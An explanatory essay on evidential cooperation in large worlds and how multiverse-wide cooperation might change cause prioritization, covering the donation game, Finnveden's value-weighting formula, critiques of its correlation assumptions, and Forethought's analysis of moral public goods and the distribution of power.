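# What multiverse-wide cooperation implies for cause prioritization and moral priorities

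## What is multiverse-wide cooperation, and why would it affect priorities?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an idea from decision theory, the study of how agents should choose given their goals and beliefs. It concerns agents too far apart to ever observe or affect each other. If two such agents make decisions in similar ways, one agent's decision to help the other's values is evidence that the other has decided likewise, and proponents of ECL treat that evidence as a reason to help. Oesterheld (2017) developed the idea at length in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), which later writers replaced with ECL. He uses "multiverse" to mean any universe big enough to hold very many agents, including a single infinite space.

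People who want to do as much good as they can with limited money and time have to rank problems against each other, which they call cause prioritization. Ordinarily, each person ranks by their own values. If ECL is right, they should also give weight to what distant strangers value, which may change their ranking. Few people have studied how much it would change. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that did some of this work, lists the literature on one page, CLR's *Overview*, and notes there that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

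### The donation game

Oesterheld starts with a game adapted from Hofstadter's 1983 magazine column, *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with either C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting the others. A player who replies C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and a player who replies D adds $5 to her own. Every player cares only about her own bank balance. The letter also says that the players all think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

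| | The other 19 choose C | The other 19 choose D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose C | $38 | $0 |
| You choose D | $43 | $5 |

Whatever the others do, you get $5 more by choosing D than by choosing C. Under standard game theory, you should therefore choose D. But if all twenty people do so, they get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each if all had chosen C.

Now suppose the other nineteen players are exact copies of you, deciding in identical circumstances. Your choice still can't cause theirs, but if people decide deterministically, you will all choose the same way. That rules out the $43 and $0 outcomes, so you get $38 if you cooperate and $5 if you defect. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality.

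Real people are not copies of each other, so what matters is how similar they have to be. Let *p* be the probability that any given other player chooses C if you choose C, and *q* the probability that she chooses C if you choose D. Choosing C then earns you 38*p* dollars on average, and choosing D earns you 38*q* + 5. C is the better choice when

38(*p* − *q*) > 5, or *p* − *q* > 5/38 ≈ 0.13.

So C has the higher expected payoff when choosing it raises each other player's chance of choosing C by more than about 13 percentage points. If each of the others has an 80% chance of matching your choice, C is worth $30.40 to you and D only $12.60. At 55%, D is worth slightly more, $22.10 compared with $20.90. Oesterheld derives the same kind of threshold for two players, where cooperating is worthwhile if the benefit to the other player exceeds your own sacrifice divided by *p* − *q*. That difference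 measures what later writers call acausal influence, which is how much your choosing an action raises the probability that another agent chooses the analogous action, with no causal link between you.

The influence disappears if you already know what the others will do. In one variation, a postal worker with a nearly flawless record of predicting replies tells you, as you hand in your card, that eighteen of the nineteen others will choose D. Your own choice is now almost no evidence of theirs, so *p* and *q* are nearly equal and D is again the better reply. Oesterheld thinks most dealings between people on Earth are like this. We usually have better evidence about what other people will do than our own decisions provide, so he expects superrationality to change little in ordinary life.

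### From twenty players to distant civilizations

Nobody has that kind of evidence about civilizations too far away to observe. Oesterheld's central claim is that agents across a large universe are in much the same position as the twenty players. Some of them reason about such problems as we do, so their choices correlate with ours. They have different goals, just as the players have different bank accounts. Each can sometimes do a lot for another's goals while setting back its own only slightly, but none can causally affect what the others decide. Johannes Treutlein calls this a collective prisoner's dilemma in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), because the agents cannot communicate and nothing could enforce an agreement.

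Oesterheld gives the example of a person who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where very little of it remains. She can keep reducing it, for a gain of 1 unit by her own values, or she can put the same effort into building a society of happy people who make art, do science and treat each other well, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Another agent, in a different part of the multiverse, cares mostly about art and about the world being interesting. Her world is already full of interesting things, but it also contains wars, loneliness and blood sports, and she could relieve much of that suffering with little effort. If the two think alike, the first one's decision to build the society is evidence that the second one relieves the suffering. Both then do better by their own values than if each had kept pursuing her own favorite goal.

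The argument has three main premises:

- The universe is large enough to contain many agents who decide as we do.
- A correlation between choices can be a reason to act even where no causal link exists.
- What happens in distant places matters to us.

Philosophers mainly dispute the second premise. It holds under evidential decision theory, on which an agent should choose the action that would be the best news about the world, but not under causal decision theory, on which only what an action brings about counts. Oesterheld concedes that most philosophers seem to favor the causal theory. Every conclusion about priorities that proponents draw from ECL depends on all three premises.

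Another assumption behind the phrase "think alike" is that agents can share a way of deciding without sharing goals. Otherwise, our correlated counterparts would want what we want, and there would be hardly anything to trade. Oesterheld defends this assumption by arguing that a decision theory is about how to reach goals, not which goals to have. Twenty sadists who played the donation game for hours of torture instead of dollars would have the same reason to choose C. He expects values and ways of deciding to be somewhat correlated in practice, but not enough to undermine the argument. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, disagrees and suspects that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. How much weight other values deserve depends heavily on who is right.

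### Whose values count

Only some values give a person reason to take part in multiverse-wide cooperation. In *Implications of ECL* (2023), Finnveden calls these values universe-wide, meaning that if you could have a large enough impact on them beyond the region your civilization can ever reach, that impact would dominate your choice. Wanting less suffering, wherever it occurs, is universe-wide, but wanting your own grandchildren to prosper is not. Most people have both kinds of values, and Finnveden offers his conclusions to them too, as advice on which priorities their universe-wide values should support when those values compete with the rest.

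Multiverse-wide cooperation excludes civilizations with purely local values. Distant agents can do nothing for them, so they lack our reason to cooperate, and our decision to cooperate is no evidence about what they will do. Finnveden makes this point in a companion post, *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*. Oesterheld had earlier illustrated it with the Namuhs, an imaginary species that thinks about decision theory more readily than humans do and cares only about Namuhs. Namuhs could not exist under our laws of physics, so we could not benefit them however closely their reasoning matched ours.

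Oesterheld adds that, in practice, cooperators must be able to form a rough idea of each other's values and have some power to serve them, and the exchange must leave everyone better off. The last condition fails in his example of two monarchs in separate universes, each with a hundred tons of steel, one of whom wants only paperclips and the other only staples. Each ton that one monarch uses for the other's goal sets back their own goal exactly as much as it advances the other's, so neither can gain by cooperating. He expects such cases to be rare, since most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible (for example, a society's citizens can be both happy and virtuous).

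Multiverse-wide cooperation does not require reciprocity. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, give an example with three agents who know that they decide alike. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. None of them can repay the agent who helps her. But all three face the same choice, to keep or to give, so A's decision is correlated with C's. If A gives to B, then C probably gives to A, who ends up with $7 instead of $1.

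The agents don't even have to form a circle. Oesterheld describes a long ladder of players who can each take $2 or pass $5 to the player below, without knowing their own positions. Nearly every player has someone above her who faces the same choice, so her decision to pass money on is good evidence that she will receive some. If players knew their positions, the one at the top would gain nothing by giving, the next could work that out and would keep her money too, and the reasoning would spread down the ladder. Players could prevent this by committing to give before learning their positions. Under those conditions, a powerful civilization has a reason to help a weak one that could never do anything in return.

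According to Oesterheld, the only agents who seem safe to exclude are those who do not cooperate in this way at all, because every cooperator knows that this rule will never affect her. A value could therefore be popular throughout the universe and still gain nothing from ECL if the agents who hold it never reason about correlated choices. Stricter rules are risky. If you help only those who can help you in return, that is evidence that agents who think like you are also choosing rules that suit them, and some of those rules will exclude you. The influence also comes in degrees. In the two-player case, the weaker the correlation, the larger the benefit to the other player must be for helping to be worthwhile. Oesterheld leaves open whether this holds in more complicated arrangements.

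### The compromise utility function

In the donation game, everyone knows which reply is cooperative, but distant agents have different options and resources, so Oesterheld needs a more general account of what they should all do. He proposes that each cooperator act, in its own part of the universe, on the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions: *u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ. Here *u*ᵢ measures how good an outcome is by cooperator *i*'s values, and λᵢ is the weight those values receive. He argues for impartial weights, chosen so that every cooperator can expect the same gain, over weights that favor one's own side. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions can each choose between a benefit for herself and a slightly larger one for the other. If both favor themselves even a little, both will choose their own benefit whenever the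 difference is small enough, and over many such choices both will end up worse off than if they had been impartial. Oesterheld is "moderately confident" that every biased set of weights forgoes some gains in this way, but he has no proof. He also does not expect anyone to write the function down soon, since people cannot formally describe even their own goals. For now, it serves as an ideal that rules of thumb can approximate.

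### What changes in practice

The simplest rule of thumb is to help the values of other cooperators whenever the benefit to them is large relative to the loss to your own. Suppose one project is worth 10 units by your values and nothing by anyone else's, while another is worth 8 by yours and 50 by those of other cooperators. The first project is better by your values alone, but the second is better, 13 to 10, if you give the others' values even a tenth of the weight of your own. Priorities change under ECL when a cause that many cooperators value overtakes one that you alone would have put first.

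Finnveden, who says he is "not particularly confident" in any single claim he makes, separates three groups whose values might gain weight in this way.

Other humans are one group that ECL gives us reason to help. The payoff comes almost entirely from very distant agents, whose cooperation our own choice makes more likely, rather than from the neighbors we help. Human values get separate treatment because they are the easiest to work with. We know for certain that evolved minds sometimes come to hold them, and that minds very like ours do, which strengthens the case for correlation. We can also serve these values without guesswork, by supporting the people who hold them, listening to their advice and staying out of conflicts with them.

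We can only make basic guesses about what evolved aliens want, for example that they would prefer having access to more space, and would prefer dealing with cooperative agents over agents prone to conflict. Finnveden puts an AI system that faithfully carries out an alien species' values in the same category, since helping the AI's values is the same as helping the species' values.

He uses "misaligned AI" to mean AI systems whose values differ greatly from what the species that built them intended. He finds the case for cooperating with distant systems of this kind more speculative, because their minds and the decisions they face probably differ from ours more than those of evolved aliens do. This makes it less likely that our choices are evidence about theirs, which is partly why he keeps misaligned AI systems as a separate group. He also doubts that humanity will manage to build and empower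 only aligned ones. If it fails, people may soon have unusual opportunities to help or harm the values of misaligned systems.

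## How much should the values of distant agents count?

Finnveden derives a formula for this weight and applies it with rough numbers. He wanted to know how much more we should care about making misaligned AI systems treat distant civilizations well, but the formula applies to any choice between promoting your own values and promoting those of a wide range of others. Its inputs are how much you cared about other civilizations' values before you heard of ECL, and how strongly your decisions correlate with those of agents who don't share your values, compared with those who do. People who have studied ECL disagree widely about the correlation, and if it is weak enough, ECL changes almost nothing.

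### The formula

Suppose there are *N* distant civilizations, each with its own universe-wide values. You can benefit either your own values by *x* units or those of one randomly chosen civilization by 1 unit. How large does *x* have to be before you should choose your own values? If the answer is 0.3, then a random civilization's values deserve 30% as much weight as yours.

Let *v(i)* be the overlap between civilization *i*'s values and your own. An overlap of 1 means you care about a benefit to its values as much as about the same benefit to yours, and 0 means you don't care about it at all. At 0.5, you would be indifferent between a certain benefit to that civilization's values and a 50% chance of an equal benefit to your own. Since you don't know which civilization you would be helping, you should use the average of *v(i)* across all of them, which is called the value overlap, *f*. One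 unit for a random civilization is worth *f* units to you, so without ECL you should favor your own values whenever *x* is greater than *f*.

To add ECL, let *c(i)* be your acausal influence on civilization *i*, the probability that it takes the analogous action if you take yours. With the remaining probability, it acts independently of you. If it has no analogous action, *c(i)* is 0. Finnveden assumes that every other civilization faces the same choice you do, between *x* units for its own values and 1 unit for a random civilization's values.

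If you benefit your own values, each civilization *i* becomes more likely, by *c(i)*, to benefit its own. You value that at *v(i)x*, so the total is *x* × Σ*c(i)v(i)*. If you benefit a random civilization instead, each of the others becomes more likely, again by *c(i)*, to do that too. You value each such act at *f*, just as you valued your own, so the total is *f* × Σ*c(i)*. You should therefore favor your own values only when

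*x* > *f* × Σ*c(i)* / Σ*c(i)v(i)*.

The right-hand side is the weight that a random civilization's values deserve under ECL. For example, suppose that 1,800 of 10,000 civilizations share your values completely and the other 8,200 don't share them at all, so that *f* is 18%. Suppose also that your choice raises the chance of the analogous choice by 3 percentage points in a like-minded civilization and by 1 point in any other. If you help your own values, then on average 54 more like-minded civilizations also help those values. Another 82 civilizations help their own values, which is worth nothing to you. If you instead help a random civilization, 136 more civilizations do the same on average, and each has an 18% chance of picking one that shares your values. That is worth about 24.5 units to you, compared with 54*x* units from helping your own values. The two are equal when *x* is about 0.45.

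The example also shows a downside of generosity under ECL. Your giving is evidence that 54 like-minded civilizations have given away resources they could have spent on values you share. Giving by the 82 others can make up for this loss only if your influence on them is strong enough.

Finnveden leaves out the direct effect of your own action because, in a large enough universe, it is negligible next to the effects of everyone correlated with you. With 10,000 civilizations, including this effect hardly changes the result. But with only 100 civilizations in the same proportions, it would make up most of the total and the weight would fall from 45% to about 28%, so the formula only works for a large universe.

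He then rewrites the weight in a form that is easier to use. Let *a* be your average acausal influence on other civilizations, weighted by how much their values overlap with yours, and let *b* be the average weighted by how much they don't. In the example, *a* is 3% and *b* is 1%. By definition, Σ*c(i)v(i)* equals *Nfa*, and the remaining influence, Σ*c(i)(1 − v(i))*, equals *N*(1 − *f*)*b*. Σ*c(i)* is the sum of the two, so the weight is

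*f* × [*Nfa* + *N*(1 − *f*)*b*] / *Nfa* = *f* + (1 − *f*)(*b*/*a*).

The first term, *f*, is the concern you already had, and the second is what ECL adds. The second term depends on the correlation ratio, *b*/*a*, rather than on the absolute strength of your influence. If you halve both *a* and *b*, the weight stays the same, as long as the universe is large enough for the remaining influence to add up.

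If *b*/*a* is 0, the weight is *f*, so ECL changes nothing. If *b*/*a* is 1, the weight is 100%, whatever *f* is. Your choice is then equally good evidence about everyone, so you are in effect choosing whether all civilizations add *x* to their own values or all add 1 to somebody's. Your values get the same share of the total either way, so you should prefer the larger total.

Civilizations that you can't influence, including those with purely local values, drop out of both sums, so their number doesn't affect the factor by which ECL multiplies your concern. Finnveden says this makes him feel better about his assumptions, since many civilizations may face no decision like ours.

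### Some rough numbers

Finnveden describes his inputs as "pretty wild guesses" and offers them mainly to show how one could approach the question. For *f*, he considers only evolved civilizations with universe-wide values, and he assumes for now that our decisions don't correlate with those of misaligned AI systems. He isn't sure what he would value after thinking it through. He gives a one-third chance to something fairly simple, such as a version of hedonistic utilitarianism (the view that only pleasure and suffering matter), and supposes that a third of the other civilizations would then value the same thing. He gives the other two-thirds to complex values that depend on many accidents of human evolution, in which case he would care about benefits to other civilizations about 10% as much as about benefits to his own. Averaging the two,

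*f* = ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10% ≈ 18%.

He feels "pretty clueless" about the correlation ratio and supposes that we correlate a third as much with civilizations that don't share our values, so *b*/*a* is ⅓. The weight is then 18% + 82% × ⅓, or about 45%, which is 2.5 times what it was without ECL. Someone who needed to produce 5.6 units for others to justify giving up 1 unit of her own now needs only 2.2.

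The table gives the weight for some other inputs, with the multiple of the original concern in brackets.

| Value overlap (*f*) | *b*/*a* = 0 | *b*/*a* = 0.1 | *b*/*a* = ⅓ | *b*/*a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% (1×) | 11% (11×) | 34% (34×) | 100% (100×) |
| 18% | 18% (1×) | 26% (1.5×) | 45% (2.5×) | 100% (5.6×) |
| 50% | 50% (1×) | 55% (1.1×) | 67% (1.3×) | 100% (2×) |

The multiples are largest for people who start out caring least. Someone with an overlap of 1% ends up giving less weight to distant civilizations than someone with an overlap of 50%, even though ECL multiplies her concern for them by much more. So a large multiple doesn't necessarily make a cause important. That also depends on how much the cause was worth before, which Finnveden deliberately doesn't estimate.

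Finnveden suspects that with much more thought he would settle on a multiplier between 1.5 and 10. At an overlap of 18%, the low end corresponds to a correlation ratio of about 0.1. The high end isn't possible at that overlap, because even full weight gives a multiplier of only 5.6. With the correlation ratio still at ⅓, a multiplier of 10 would need an overlap of less than 4%. The range therefore covers quite different views about both correlation and how much humans have in common with aliens. Elsewhere, Finnveden writes that he would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give random alien values more than half the weight of our own. With his figure for *f*, that amounts to expecting a correlation ratio below about 0.4.

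He averages over his two guesses about his own values, though he concedes that this is "by no means obvious" as a way to handle moral uncertainty. Averaging hides quite a large difference between the two results. ECL multiplies his concern by about 1.7 if he ends up with the simple values (*f* = ⅓) and by 4 if he ends up with the complex ones (*f* = 10%).

Finnveden makes a separate estimate for other humans. He imagines people who mainly want to bring about good futures and people who mainly want to prevent bad ones, and asks how much evidence a decision by someone in one group gives about the decisions of distant people in the other. He guesses that his own decision is at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do, and concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about their values as about his own. To see why, suppose that the groups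 are equally large and neither cares about the other's goals. Let *a* be how much evidence your decision gives about people who share your values, and *b* how much it gives about people in the other group. Helping the other group then sets back your goals in proportion to *a*, because like-minded people make the same sacrifice, and advances them in proportion to *b*, because people in the other group help you too. The weight on the other group's values is therefore *b*/*a*, or 2*b*/*a* if that group is twice as large as yours.

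The 10% for humans and the 45% for aliens aren't directly comparable. The 10% is a minimum and leaves out any concern we already have for what other people want, while the 45% is a single guess that includes 18 points of such concern. So the lower figure for humans doesn't contradict his view that ECL gives us more reason to care about human values than about alien ones.

### Do other civilizations face a similar choice?

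The formula assumes that distant civilizations have options like ours, an assumption Finnveden calls "a bit shaky, but ok for a first-pass analysis." He suggests it would be nearly true if we had to choose between slightly more work on making AI systems share our values and slightly more work on making them cooperative toward distant civilizations. Other species that build AI could face the same decision, with a similar *x*. He also thinks quite different decisions could be analogous, as long as the agents are all choosing between their own values and a broad variety of values, and are making similar calculations.

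Finnveden also has to make an assumption about how benefits compare across different values. ECL requires a common scale for this because it makes what other civilizations can do for us matter. Without ECL, we would care about their values only insofar as they overlap with ours. He assumes, roughly, that they would appreciate our help about as much as we would appreciate theirs, and that our opportunities to help aren't unusually good or bad.

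If each of the others instead gives up as much as we do but can deliver only half a unit to a random civilization, the weight falls from 45% to about 23%. If they can deliver less than about 0.4 units, the weight drops below 18%, and ECL becomes a reason to help strangers less than we would have without it. This is because nearly all the losses and gains in the formula come from what correlated agents do, and in this case most of them would be making a bad trade.

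Agents with unequal opportunities could do better by agreeing on a rule that accounts for those differences, but they would have to settle on the same rule without talking to each other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* treats this more formally, as a bargaining problem. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden considers an algorithm that all agents could follow in their own situations. Agents following it would depart from their own values only when they should expect to gain by doing so. The algorithm would also divide the gains fairly, and it would have to either be a natural choice for everyone to coordinate on or still work if agents arrived at somewhat different versions of it.

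The reason for following such an algorithm doesn't depend on anyone's particular circumstances. He therefore finds it plausible that one agent's choice to follow it is closely analogous to another's, even if following it leads them to do very different things. This would also help with the correlation ratio, because the choice wouldn't depend on the agent's values either.

However, adopting a general rule is easy, and the sacrifice comes later, when following the rule means giving up something specific. You then face a new decision, in circumstances that few distant agents share. If you can still back out, this later decision determines whether you cooperate, and it may be evidence only about agents in much the same position. To avoid this problem, the abstract choice would have to bind you, and it isn't clear that people can bind themselves in this way.

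### Do we correlate with agents who want other things?

The case for a high correlation ratio builds on Oesterheld's point that agents can share a way of deciding without sharing goals. Finnveden applies this to the two groups of humans. People who mainly want to create good futures and people who mainly want to prevent bad ones face nearly the same argument, with the values swapped, so your reaction to it should be about equally good evidence about both groups. He adds that some real people in both groups think about ECL in similar ways. However, they are few and have probably read much the same literature, so their agreement is only weak evidence about strangers on other planets.

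He also gives a counterargument. Most of what you know about how people respond to ECL comes from watching them, and your own decision may add information mainly about people who especially resemble you. Suppose you have seen 100 people study the argument, and 30 of them acted on it. If you act on it too, making 31 out of 101, your estimate of the share of people in general who do so rises by less than one percentage point. But your decision might be your best evidence about people with your temperament and background. If sharing your values is an important part of that resemblance, *b* will be much smaller than *a*. Finnveden is quite uncertain, but leans toward thinking that his decisions are somewhat, but not hugely, weaker evidence about people with other values.

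DiGiovanni thinks the gap is plausibly much bigger, and sketches a model of decision-making to support this. He concludes that ECL may not be action-guiding for humans and early AI systems, and probably not for advanced superintelligences either. In Finnveden's formula, this means *b*/*a* is close to zero and the weight is close to *f*. DiGiovanni has since written that his post "basically holds up," with some disclaimers, though he doesn't consider it that important compared with other topics.

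Jim argues for a similar conclusion in more detail in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. He wrote it in 2023 and warns that it overstates his confidence and may not reflect his current views. He also thinks DiGiovanni makes the same case better. Jim accepts that people should in theory cooperate with distant agents, but doubts that this should change what they do.

Jim thinks two agents' decisions correlate only if they share a decision theory, process information in similar enough ways, and have seen compatible evidence. For example, suppose Alice wants to spend her career reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Her reaction to an argument might depend on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person who tells her about it, so even two versions of Alice on different days might come to different conclusions. An agent who meets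 all these conditions most likely does so because it shares a lot of history with her, and that history will also have shaped its values. Jim compares this to biology, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor, and convergent evolution is the rarer explanation.

If correlation is fragile, both *a* and *b* are lower, since most agents who share Alice's values also differ from her in mood, upbringing and many other respects. Fragility alone therefore doesn't imply that the ratio is low. The claim about common origins is the more damaging part of this argument, because it gives a reason for correlation and shared values to occur together.

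How much a common origin matters for ECL depends on how agents decide whether to accept it. If accepting ECL is mostly a matter of following an argument correctly, agents with nothing else in common could converge on it, just as calculators from unrelated manufacturers give the same sum because they follow the rules of arithmetic. If it depends on how a person happens to feel about a strange argument, a common origin matters a great deal. Humans seem closer to the second case than Oesterheld's examples of idealized players suggest, but nobody has measured how close.

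Jim also treats correlation as all or nothing, for simplicity, whereas Finnveden's *c(i)* comes in degrees. This matters because weak influence on a very large number of agents can outweigh strong influence on a few. Suppose that one in every trillion agents who share your values is a near-copy of you, whose decision always matches yours. If your influence on each of the others is one in a million, together they contribute a million times as much to the total as the near-copies do. Near-copies dominate only if your influence on each of the others is smaller than the fraction of agents who are near-copies.

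### Acting on an uncertain ratio

Someone who is torn between these views should average *a* and *b* separately and then divide, rather than averaging the ratios, because the expected costs and benefits depend on *a* and *b* themselves.

Suppose she gives a 99% chance to the view that she correlates only with near-copies, so that *a* is one in a trillion and *b* is zero. She gives the other 1% to the view that she has a one-in-a-million influence on everybody, whatever they value. Averaging the ratio of *b* to *a* across the two views would give 0.01. But nearly all of her expected influence comes from the second view, in which *a* and *b* are equal, so the ratio of their averages is almost exactly 1. She should act as if the second view were true, because her choice affects so little if the first is true.

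Treutlein proposed a similar wager for acting as if we correlate with agents who aren't exact copies of us, and Finnveden links to it in his discussion of the correlation ratio. A commenter on Finnveden's post objected that such agents may still strongly share our values. Following the wager would then just mean pursuing those values.

The objection points to a third view, on which influence is broad but mostly limited to agents who share your values. On this view *a* is one in a million, as before, but *b* is zero. The stakes are large on both broad views, so the wager gives no reason to favor either. If our undecided person thinks the third view is nine times as likely as the view that influence reaches everybody, her ratio is about 0.1, however likely she thinks it is that only near-copies count. So the wager answers worries about fragility fairly well, at least for people willing to let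 small chances of enormous stakes guide them, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's claim that correlation follows values.

Even a low correlation ratio can matter if others gain much more than the agent gives up. In Oesterheld's example of the happy society, the builder gives up 1 unit to produce 100 for others. If those others are about as common as agents like her, a ratio of 0.02 makes the society worth 2 units to her, so she should build it. At 0.005 it is worth only half a unit, so she should keep reducing suffering instead.

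## Why would widely shared values gain weight?

Some goods benefit others far more than they burden the agent who provides them, because many agents value them. A unit of something that a thousand agents value benefits all thousand instead of just one. Oesterheld infers that values common among cooperators, which he calls universalist, may become somewhat more important for everyone who takes part in multiverse-wide cooperation, though he adds that the case "is not entirely clear."

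He uses a simplified calculation to show why the number of beneficiaries matters. Suppose you are one of *n* agents who decide exactly alike and have unrelated goals. Each agent can produce either *b*ₒwₙ units for its own values or *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ units for each of *k* agents picked at random. If you help others, all *n* agents do the same, and each has a *k*/*n* chance of picking you, so you can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ = *k* × *b*ₒₜₕₑᵣ units. With one beneficiary, helping is worthwhile only if you can serve a stranger's values more efficiently than your own. With a thousand, it is worthwhile even if you serve each of them only a little more than a thousandth as well. If every cooperator values the same good, *k* reaches its maximum, *n*.

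Real agents have a mixture of concerns. Oesterheld imagines people who all care about justice, welfare and freedom but also have many private concerns, such as their own interests or loyalty to their tribe. They can all gain by moving resources from the private concerns to the shared ones.

Suppose 100 agents have equal weights in the compromise utility function. Each gets half a unit of utility from every unit of a shared good and half a unit from every unit of her own private good. If each produces one unit of her private good, each gets half a unit of utility. If each produces one unit of the shared good instead, each gets 50 units. The private goods together have half the total weight in the compromise, as they did before anyone cooperated. But that half is split among 100 goods, and a single project can rarely serve many of them.

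A value is shared in this sense only if the same outcome satisfies everyone who holds it. Nearly everybody wants to be comfortable, but one person's comfort doesn't make anyone else comfortable, so wanting your own comfort isn't a shared value, however common it is. Finnveden points out that universe-wide values aren't necessarily widely shared either. Someone who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, wherever they are, has universe-wide values that hardly anybody shares. Oesterheld treats sharing as a matter of degree. He guesses that valuing eternal flames is much more common in the multiverse than most religions are, but less common than caring about justice.

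### A million people with a galaxy each

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor for the research organization Forethought, works through a larger example. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as poverty relief in distant countries. The essay traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he benefits equally from poverty relief whether he or someone else pays for it. People might therefore be willing to contribute only if everyone else did.

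Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself or with something everyone values, such as civilizations of flourishing people. A galaxy of the shared good is worth 1 unit to her, a galaxy of her own simulations is worth 1,000, and simulations of anyone else are worth nothing. The outcomes are as follows.

| | All others fund simulations | All others fund the shared good |
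|---|---|---|
| You fund simulations | 1,000 | 1,000,999 |
| You fund the shared good | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Each gets 1,000 units by her own values if they all fund simulations, and a million if they all fund the shared good. But whatever the others do, she gets 999 more units by spending her own galaxy on simulations. This is the donation game again, with many more players.

Now suppose that the galaxy owners' decisions are correlated. Let *p* be the amount by which your funding the shared good raises each other owner's chance of funding it. You give up 999 units and can expect 999,999*p* in return, so you should fund the shared good when

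*p* > 999/999,999 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

Your choice has to be evidence that about a thousand more of the others will make the same choice. In the donation game, the threshold was 13 percentage points because only nineteen other players could make up for your sacrifice.

Forethought applies ECL to distant agents and discusses ordinary coordination among the galaxy owners separately. If you spend a dollar on simulations of yourself, that is evidence that correlated agents do the same, but you value their simulations only if they are exact copies of you (and perhaps not even then). If you spend the dollar on the shared good, you value what every one of them produces. The benefit of switching therefore depends on the ratio

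(correlated agents who value the shared good) / (correlated agents who share your private values).

In the galaxy example, this multiplier has to be above 1,000. The essay notes that each agent should really count in proportion to how strongly her decision correlates with yours. If every correlated agent values the shared good, the weighted multiplier is

1 + (*b*/*a*) × (1 − *f*)/*f*,

where *f* is now the share of agents who have your private values. This is the same multiple that Finnveden's formula gives for concern about distant civilizations. When only one agent in a million shares your private values, a correlation ratio (*b*/*a*) of ⅓ gives a multiplier of more than 333,000. Even a ratio of 0.001 gives about 1,000, just enough to make the shared good worthwhile.

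Widely shared goods can be worth funding even when the correlation ratio is far too low to justify much concern for a random stranger's values. Forethought suggests that the multiplier could exceed 10³⁰. But if the correlation ratio is zero, as the strongest version of DiGiovanni's argument would suggest, the multiplier is 1 no matter how large the universe is. The essay's three authors disagree about how closely private values correlate with ways of making decisions, and therefore about how large the multiplier is.

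### Does it matter how many people hold power?

Without ECL, shared goods do best when many people hold power and can coordinate. The essay illustrates this with a world of 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person wants some basic goods, which quickly become less valuable to her as she gets more of them. Beyond that, she values simulations of herself 5 billion times as much as a shared good.

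| | Basic goods | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person controls everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If 10 billion people coordinate, each extra dollar that one person gives comes with a dollar from everyone else, $10 billion in all. That is enough to make giving worthwhile even for someone who values a dollar spent on simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar given, but it wouldn't be if fewer than 5 billion people shared power. Forethought thinks people may well prefer private goods by factors of thousands or millions, and finds a factor of a few billion somewhat plausible. It therefore tentatively recommends distributing power widely.

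It also recommends keeping governments that can tax people to pay for shared goods, because voluntary agreements are vulnerable to free-riding. In one of its models, 1,000 people each value the shared good 1% as much as their own simulations. Each can sign a contract to pay a dollar toward it, but the contract takes effect only if at least 90% sign. If it does, each signer gets at least $9 worth of value for her dollar. Yet in the model's equilibrium, the contract takes effect only about a third of the time, because each person hopes that enough others will sign without her.

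ECL would remove this temptation, because an agent who keeps her money should expect correlated agents to keep theirs. A lone ruler would have the same reason to contribute, since her partners live elsewhere in the universe. The ruler in the table would fund the shared good if her multiplier were above 5 billion. Forethought therefore favors encouraging ECL. It considers the distribution of power on Earth much less important for funding shared goods if those in charge act on ECL.

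The two recommendations are partly substitutes. If future rulers will probably accept ECL, this argument for spreading power is weaker, though there may be many other reasons to spread it. If they will probably reject ECL, or think their choices correlate with those of too few others, ordinary coordination matters more.

The authors also suggest that what the shared goods are may matter more than how much people care about them. In the linear examples, someone who cares only slightly about the shared good still moves all her remaining spending to it once the multiplier is large enough. This would be bad if the good people agreed on were worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers. Cooperation could also make a group easier to threaten with something all its members dislike. The authors don't expect threats to leave the group worse off overall by its own values, but they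 think people with downside-focused values might lose.

### When do shared values gain less?

These all-or-nothing results depend on people valuing each additional unit as much as the last. Oesterheld concedes that his argument treats an agent's values as a weighted sum of shared and private concerns, and that real preferences may not take this form. He suggests that most people care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold. An agent can therefore keep devoting resources to a strong private concern with diminishing returns until that concern is satisfied, even when a shared good would benefit many others.

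Forethought expects very rich people to satisfy such concerns quickly, so any linear preferences they have would determine most of their spending. But Forethought is very uncertain about this, and it describes another model that fits present behavior better, in which people devote a fixed share of their resources to shared goods regardless of price. Donors today, for example, rarely give a much larger share of their income after learning that charities are more effective than they thought. Even an enormous multiplier would not change how such people divide their money.

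Distributing power more widely can also reduce spending on shared goods. If everyone wants a fixed amount of private goods before spending anything on shared ones, a million people will set aside a million times as much for private goods as a single ruler would, leaving less for shared goods. Among the kinds of preferences checked, coordination never reduced spending on shared goods, but spreading power sometimes did.

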